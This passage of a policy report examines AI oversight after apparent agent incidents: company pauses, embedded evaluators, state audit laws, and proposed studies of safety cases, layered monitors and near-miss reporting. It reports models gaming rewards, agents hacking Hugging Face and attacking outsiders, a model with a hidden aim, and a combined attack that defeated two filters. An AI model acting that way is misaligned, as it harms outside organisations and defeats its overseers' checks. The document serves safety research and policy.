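Both companies have shown that they can stop some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the models OpenAI planned to release. The company now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If a system raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

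The new rule corrects the mistake made on 27 June, when work continued unless someone could show that it was dangerous. Pausing training, like calling off a landing on an aircraft carrier, is usually safe, because the company loses only time and money.

Anthropic stopped some work before any of its incidents became known. In February it threw away three days of training after one of its models began to game its rewards. By the spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. It later moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. After the July discoveries, it paused its riskier training for several weeks and also paused its outside cybersecurity tests.

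The companies made real sacrifices to pause, which is evidence against the view that AI companies will never put safety first. The pauses are weaker evidence that the companies will stop at the right time. Anthropic's freeze did not cover the tests in which its models were already attacking outsiders, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks. OpenAI paused its training only after the attack on Hugging Face. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, which a reactor operator cannot do after the regulator has closed a plant.

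### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the late-May observations and the alert of 27 June, so the investigation could explain the agents' behavior much better than it could explain why OpenAI had not stopped them.

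METR has since called for fuller independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its origin in training and check whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that these could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation closer to this kind. METR will examine Anthropic's four cases for at least eight weeks, can ask for records from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information.

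In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who say that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies dispute parts of that account.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined secrets, and METR may object in public. Newer evaluators get less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

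OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's agreement lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects the company from rumours, but after an incident, an investigator looking for a suppressed warning would depend on the company to confirm it.

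Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October and said they had mishandled confidential information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Aviation avoids this problem by telling people beforehand which reports the authorities will protect and by sending those reports to an organisation that cannot punish anyone.

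Financial ties between AI companies and their evaluators create the same difficulty that Boeing had with its inspectors. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

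*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed stricter arrangements in January, before most of these events. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions, and models that only employees use. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from such a model. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait for a period before moving between an auditing job and one at an AI company. An official body would check the auditors, as one does for the accountants who audit American listed companies.

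Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state how much confidence they deserve, on a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which it recommends soon for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. INPO can visit every two years because a reactor stays much the same between visits, whereas an AI company may train several new models in that time.

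### Competition and shared fear

American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at once. INPO's inspectors are useful partly because they know how other plants work and take what they learn home with them. An evaluator confined to one company can still find that company's faults, but other companies won't learn from them unless the evaluator can publish its findings.

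Competitors can still share safety lessons, as airlines do. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and later used OpenAI's published details to build new tests. In August 2025 the two companies had also published the results of testing each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes. That was a small step towards peer inspection, but it covered finished models and not how either company worked, so it could not have revealed a test environment with an open internet connection.

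Victor thinks the small number of leading companies would make an AI version of INPO easier to start. But he doubts that the incidents so far are frightening enough, and any company that refuses to join could gain customers while the others slow down. He also thinks the American government can no longer credibly threaten companies with something worse. Bhardwaj argues that private regulation works only when a government backs it, and otherwise may become a cartel or a public-relations exercise.

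The history of the older industries supports Bhardwaj on this point. Companies in Responsible Care were frightened and had written codes, but they faced no inspectors or penalties, and they polluted no less than other companies. INPO's members were frightened too, but they also faced inspectors, an insurer that charged for bad grades, and a regulator that could close a plant. AI companies now have some of that fear and are getting a few inspectors, whom they chose themselves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits as a condition of their own purchases and to clarify insurers' responsibility for AI risks, which would give a careless company something to lose before an accident. Until then, an AI company in the position of Peach Bottom's owner could receive a harsh report from its evaluators and continue training.

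## The research that would establish transfer, and the decisions that depend on it

From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new duty that neither California nor New York imposes. The law relies on auditors being able to tell a careful developer from a dangerous one. Safety inspectors in West Virginia declared a chemical plant very safe shortly before it had an accident, and researchers have hardly tested whether auditors of AI developers would do better.

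Governments and companies are making several such decisions before the evidence exists. They cannot avoid this by waiting, because going without a safeguard is also a decision. But they can choose which safeguards to rely on for now, and collect evidence while those safeguards are in place.

### Rules that assume an answer

The governor of Illinois signed the law in July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration to such state laws. Like the laws in California and New York, it also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days for most reports (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). Shorter deadlines begin in 2027 in New York (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety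 and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

| | Start date | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | No yearly audit |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the most urgent | No yearly audit |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Every year from 2028 |
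| European Union | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | No yearly audit, but the code calls for outside tests of many models |

A developer can meet these deadlines and still report very little. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not count. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that developers should also have to notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development or testing.

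Congress may change the state rules before the first Illinois audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that is more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party takes control of Congress in January, but that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

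The Trump administration's main effort so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and oversight by the company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it allows for later laws based on the same measures.

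On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed that each company should hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled what the auditor should check.

None of the three state laws sets how much authority a customer may give an agent. According to National Law Review, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a developer under New York's law, so the pharmacy chain must decide for itself whether its agent may permanently delete records. Plaut argues that companies should not use agents for high-stakes work unless they can at least partly supervise them, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some to do so anyway.

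### Two ways to be wrong

A safeguard borrowed from another industry may not work for AI, yet people may trust it and take risks they would otherwise have refused, as the shuttle managers did when they relied on *Challenger*'s backup seal.

Someone who rejects a safeguard may lose protection that would have worked. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and towed coal barges into a gale off New Jersey, where the barges sank. An American court found the tugs' owners at fault in 1932 because a radio cost little compared with the cargo, even though most tug owners did not supply one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use this case to argue that voluntary AI standards may already have legal force, since American courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution that its competitors also omit. If so, the White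 House accord might matter in court.

A company can compare the two errors with a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a safeguard works for AI and c its cost. If it works, it prevents harm worth B. If it doesn't, misplaced trust in it causes extra harm worth D. The safeguard is worth adopting when

p > (c + D) ÷ (B + D)

Suppose the pharmacy chain considers a program that raises an alarm when the agent changes an unusual number of records. The program costs £10,000 a year and would prevent £200,000 of damage a year if it worked. If the chain keeps all its other protections, D is zero, and a 5% chance that the program works is enough to justify it. But if managers trusted the alarm so much that they stopped checking the backups, and this added £300,000 of damage a year if the alarm did not work, the chain would need to be 62% sure that it works.

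How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on how people use a safeguard as well as on what it costs. A company can add an alarm on weak evidence if nobody relaxes other precautions because of it. It needs much better evidence for a safety case or an audit used to decide whether a model is safe to release, because misplaced trust could then lead directly to the harm. Like the rule for when an agent should act, the formula doesn't help if nobody can estimate the loss.

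The table applies this reasoning to some safeguards that companies could adopt now.

| Safeguard | Main cost | How it could give false assurance | Reasonable use for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding records instead of deleting them | Storage space | Nobody looks at what the agent hid | Adopt it, and have a person check before anything disappears for good |
| Checking that a test environment is really offline | Some of an engineer's time | Staff assume that one check is valid forever | Adopt it, and repeat the check after every change |
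| Near-miss reports | Staff time | A falling count means only that people report less | Adopt them, and also count near misses from the agents' logs |
| Hazard analysis | Weeks or months of work for a few people | People treat the finished list as complete | Adopt it for agents with access to important systems |
| A second AI model as a monitor | Computing power | Both models miss the same actions | Add it, but do not multiply the two miss rates |
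| A safety case or audit | Months of work and access for outsiders | The company releases a dangerous model | Require it, and keep strict limits on the model as well |
| Permanent deletion by an agent with good test results | Very little at first | The tests missed the situation that matters | Wait |

The low-cost safeguards in the table mostly keep mistakes recoverable or make them visible. Giving an agent permission to delete records also costs little, and may save the chain money, but it removes a protection. The chain should therefore require stronger evidence before granting that permission than before adopting any of the safeguards.

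### Predicting the causes of an incident

Supporters of hazard analysis say it finds the causes of accidents in advance. To test this, researchers could ask several teams to analyse the same agent before a company starts using it. Some teams would use STPA, the method Mylius applied to AI, and others would use the company's usual workshops. Someone outside the company would keep the dated results. A year later, judges who did not know which method each team had used would compare the results with investigators' findings on each incident and near miss.

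The researchers would measure the share of actual causes that each team had named precisely enough for an engineer to act on. Each team would submit only its 30 most important causes, because it could otherwise score well by listing hundreds of vague possibilities. The judges would also score lists written for a different agent. If the lists written for the tested agent included 12 of the 20 actual causes and the lists written for the other agent included 11, the teams would have learned almost nothing specific to the tested agent. That result would count against transfer, as would a finding that STPA did no better than the workshops.

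The nuclear industry provides an unplanned example. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than a large pipe bursting, which had worried engineers most. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, partly because the study understated its own uncertainty. Two months later, a small leak and operators' mistakes caused much of the core at Three Mile Island to melt, so the study had correctly identified the type of accident even if its numbers were faulty.

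Nancy Leveson has described a more controlled comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute. The institute asked analysts to examine the design of a nuclear plant system without telling them about an accident that had already happened there. By her account, only the analysts who used STPA found the cause. However, she helped develop STPA, and the comparison covered only one accident.

Rismani and colleagues, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and an older method revealed hazards in machine learning systems but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Rismani and colleagues did not test whether the hazards they found were the ones that later caused harm. Several companies now run agents on a large scale, so researchers could collect enough near misses to test this within a year or two.

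### Planting flaws for reviewers to find

A safety case is useful only if reviewers notice when it is wrong. Researchers could take a sound safety case for an AI agent and write several versions, each with known flaws. One version might count two monitors as independent although both use the same model. Another might cite tests of an earlier model, and a third might leave out a way for the agent to reach the internet. They would give the versions at random to company staff, professional auditors and safety engineers from other industries. Some reviewers would get the original, so nobody could score well by rejecting everything.

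The researchers would record how many flaws each reviewer found, how many false objections they raised, and whether they approved the agent. Approval matters most, since a reviewer may mention a serious flaw and still approve the agent. If reviewers approved the flawed cases about as often as the sound one, safety cases would not protect people from AI in the way their supporters claim. Another group of reviewers would get the same evidence in an ordinary report, to show whether the structure of a safety case helps.

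In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent about 600 reviewers papers that contained nine major errors each. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average, and a short training course made little difference. Reviewing a paper is usually unpaid work that takes a few hours, so paid auditors with months to work should do better. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that an expert will find most of the flaws in a long technical document.

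In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the inside of the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is a small sample, but it suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to see.

States could run such tests on the auditors they will rely on. Illinois has a year to do this between the start of its law and the start of the audits. New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre could build the flawed cases. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for research on the quality of auditors and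 to publish the results. Reviewers may try harder when they know they are in a study, so auditors should also encounter planted flaws in their ordinary work. Airports test their screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Even an excellent auditor may miss a serious danger if the audit's scope is too narrow. Illinois requires an audit of the developer's compliance, but a developer could comply fully with a safety framework that overlooks its most dangerous activity. The study should therefore include cases where a company followed all its own rules but the rules were inadequate.

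### Counting what gets past every layer

A company may multiply the miss rates of its safety layers to estimate how often a dangerous action would get past all of them. It can check that estimate by planting dangerous actions in an agent's work and recording which layers catch each one. Every layer has to examine every planted action, even those another layer has already stopped, because otherwise the company can't tell whether two layers miss the same actions.

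Suppose a company plants 10,000 actions. A monitoring program misses 200 of them and human reviewers miss 300. If the misses were unrelated, about six actions would get past both. If 60 do, a company that assumed the misses were unrelated has underestimated the danger by a factor of ten. The reviewers are still useful because they catch 140 of the 200 actions the program missed.

The study could therefore support one claim about transfer and refute another. The claim that an extra layer helps would fail only if the reviewers caught almost none of what the program missed. The claim that companies can multiply the miss rates, as engineers do for unrelated pumps, would fail if the rate of joint misses were well above the product. In that case, the company could use the beta-factor model for shared causes or the joint rate it has measured.

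Researchers have found that programs written separately by several people or AI agents fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. They have done less to measure joint failure in complete sets of protections around an agent. Such a study needs an opponent that learns, because actions planted at random test the layers only against a hazard that does not search for weaknesses. One group of testers should receive the same feedback a real agent would, such as an error message from the layer that stopped it.

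In 2025, Ian McKenzie and colleagues gave a language model one filter to block dangerous requests and another to block dangerous answers. In one set of tests, no ordinary attack got through. They then found a way past each part separately and combined these methods into one attack, which succeeded in 71% of attempts. A company that had run only the ordinary attacks would have thought its defenses were nearly perfect.

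### Raising the stakes

Developers can teach an agent caution through mistakes that do little harm, such as deleting a draft or moving the wrong meeting. They need to know whether it will be equally careful with the only copy of a hospital's records. The stakes and the kind of task both differ between these cases, so a good experiment would vary them separately. After the training, researchers would test the agent on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each with low and high stakes. They would also test a copy of the model without the training, because some recent models are already careful in certain situations.

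Each task should be paired with a closely matched one in which the agent ought to act, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The training has failed to transfer if it makes the agent more careful only in familiar tasks, or if the improvement disappears as the stakes rise.

To measure how well flight simulator training transfers to real aircraft, aviation psychologists train some student pilots partly in a simulator and others only in aircraft, then compare how many flying hours each group needs to pass the same test. If ten hours in the simulator save five hours in the air, the transfer ratio is 0.5. Researchers can make this comparison because student pilots eventually fly a real aircraft under supervision. They can't do the same for AI agents and catastrophic risks, because nobody can responsibly give an agent a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

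Researchers can come closer to real conditions by giving an agent a real task and secretly keeping a way to undo its mistakes. A company could let an agent work on a live database where deletion appears permanent, while engineers keep a copy that the agent cannot see. This test is harder to recognise than one set in an invented power station. The method works for data and some payments, but not for medicine or machinery.

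It is also hard for outsiders to tell what is unfamiliar to a language model, because companies rarely publish their training data. Outsiders would therefore struggle to test language models for the failure seen in CoinRun, where an agent competently pursued the wrong goal. Plaut knows of no demonstration of this failure outside video games. Developers have the training data, so they would have to run the test themselves or let outside researchers search the data.

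Plaut also suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, which would test methods of asking for help where a mistake has serious consequences. Another project would study whether agents learn from close calls. A driver who narrowly misses another car knows that something went badly wrong, but an agent that learns only from results would treat the same event as a success. Plaut points out that existing mathematical models handle this badly because they assume that similar situations have similar results, while a near miss and a crash can be almost identical until the last moment. If agents trained on close calls avoided the related disasters in a simulation, near misses would have some value for agents as well as for the people who supervise them.

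### Whether reporting reduces incidents

The obvious way to test a reporting scheme is to compare the rate of incidents before and after it starts. This needs more incidents than one might expect. Suppose investigators count *a* incidents before the scheme and *b* after it, over equal numbers of agent tasks. If the incidents are independent, the natural logarithm of *a* ÷ *b* has a standard error (a measure of how much it varies by chance) of about

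√(1/a + 1/b)

Halving the rate changes this logarithm by 0.693. The investigators want an 80% chance of detecting a halving and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The change must therefore be about 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error can be at most 0.693 ÷ 2.8, or 0.2475. Because *b* is half of *a*, the standard error is √(3/*a*). Solving for *a* gives about 49 incidents before the scheme and 24 after it.

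If the industry had eight serious incidents a year, the investigators would need just over six years of records from before the scheme and the same from after it. By then, companies would have replaced their models many times. If companies recorded 400 near misses a year, the investigators would need only a little over six weeks of records on each side. The investigators therefore have to measure near misses instead, and check separately that near misses have the same causes as serious incidents.

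The investigators may still need more than 49 near misses, because near misses may not be independent. Many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face for the same reasons, and counting each agent separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence. If near misses come in groups that triple the variance of the counts, the investigators need about 147 before the scheme and 73 after it.

To measure the scheme's success, investigators should search the agents' logs, as Anthropic did, with the same program before and after the scheme begins. The number of reports cannot measure success, just as it does not measure safety in aviation. If staff reported many more near misses but the rate in the logs did not fall, the scheme would have improved reporting without improving safety.

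Even a real fall in harm may have a cause other than the borrowed strategy. In Michigan, bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care fell by up to two-thirds after hospitals adopted a programme built around a short checklist. English hospitals copied the programme in stages from 2009, and their infections also fell by more than half. But infections were falling at hospitals that had not yet joined, so the researchers could not attribute the fall to the programme. A before-and-after comparison alone would have looked like clear evidence that the programme had transferred successfully.

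The American laws will not provide a good comparison group, because the same few companies must obey all of them. A company could create one by introducing a reporting scheme to its teams in random order over several months. During that time, teams with the scheme could be compared with teams still waiting for it, all using the same models. If near misses fell equally fast in both groups, that would count against transfer, unless the teams with the scheme had passed on what they learned.

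Public records will be of limited help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, though the state must publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027. The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires each report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but not how many tasks the company's agents carried out. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a rise from one incident a year to two means that incidents per task went up or down. Legislators could fix this by adding a line for the number of tasks to the form.

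### More capable systems

All these studies test existing models, while the most important decisions concern later ones. Researchers can repeat a study on each new generation and look for a trend. If human reviewers caught 70% of what a monitor missed with one model, 60% with the next and 45% with the one after, the company would know human review was getting weaker as a protection. A steady result would be more encouraging, but it could still change suddenly if a new model learned to recognise planted actions.

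Researchers can also simulate a future gap in ability by giving the agent weaker supervisors. They might ask reviewers without programming experience, or a small model, to find faults that a much stronger agent has hidden. If the protection still works, the company has some reason to expect it to work when the agent is better than its best reviewers. However, the researchers still choose the faults, and a more capable agent might find a kind that none of them has imagined.

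A result is easier to extend to new models when it does not depend on how the agent thinks. An agent without permission to erase hidden records cannot erase them by mistake, however it reasons, although an agent better at hacking might obtain the permission. By contrast, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning depends on the agent writing down what matters. Researchers should therefore find out why a safeguard worked, for instance by removing one part at a time, and report the reason and the abilities that would defeat the safeguard. Developers can then test a new model for those abilities before relying on the old result.

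Another limit of the caution experiments is that they reveal carelessness much more readily than unwillingness to be careful. Even after good results, a company should increase an agent's authority in stages, starting with actions that people can reverse, and should withhold the extra authority from a new model until it has passed the same studies.
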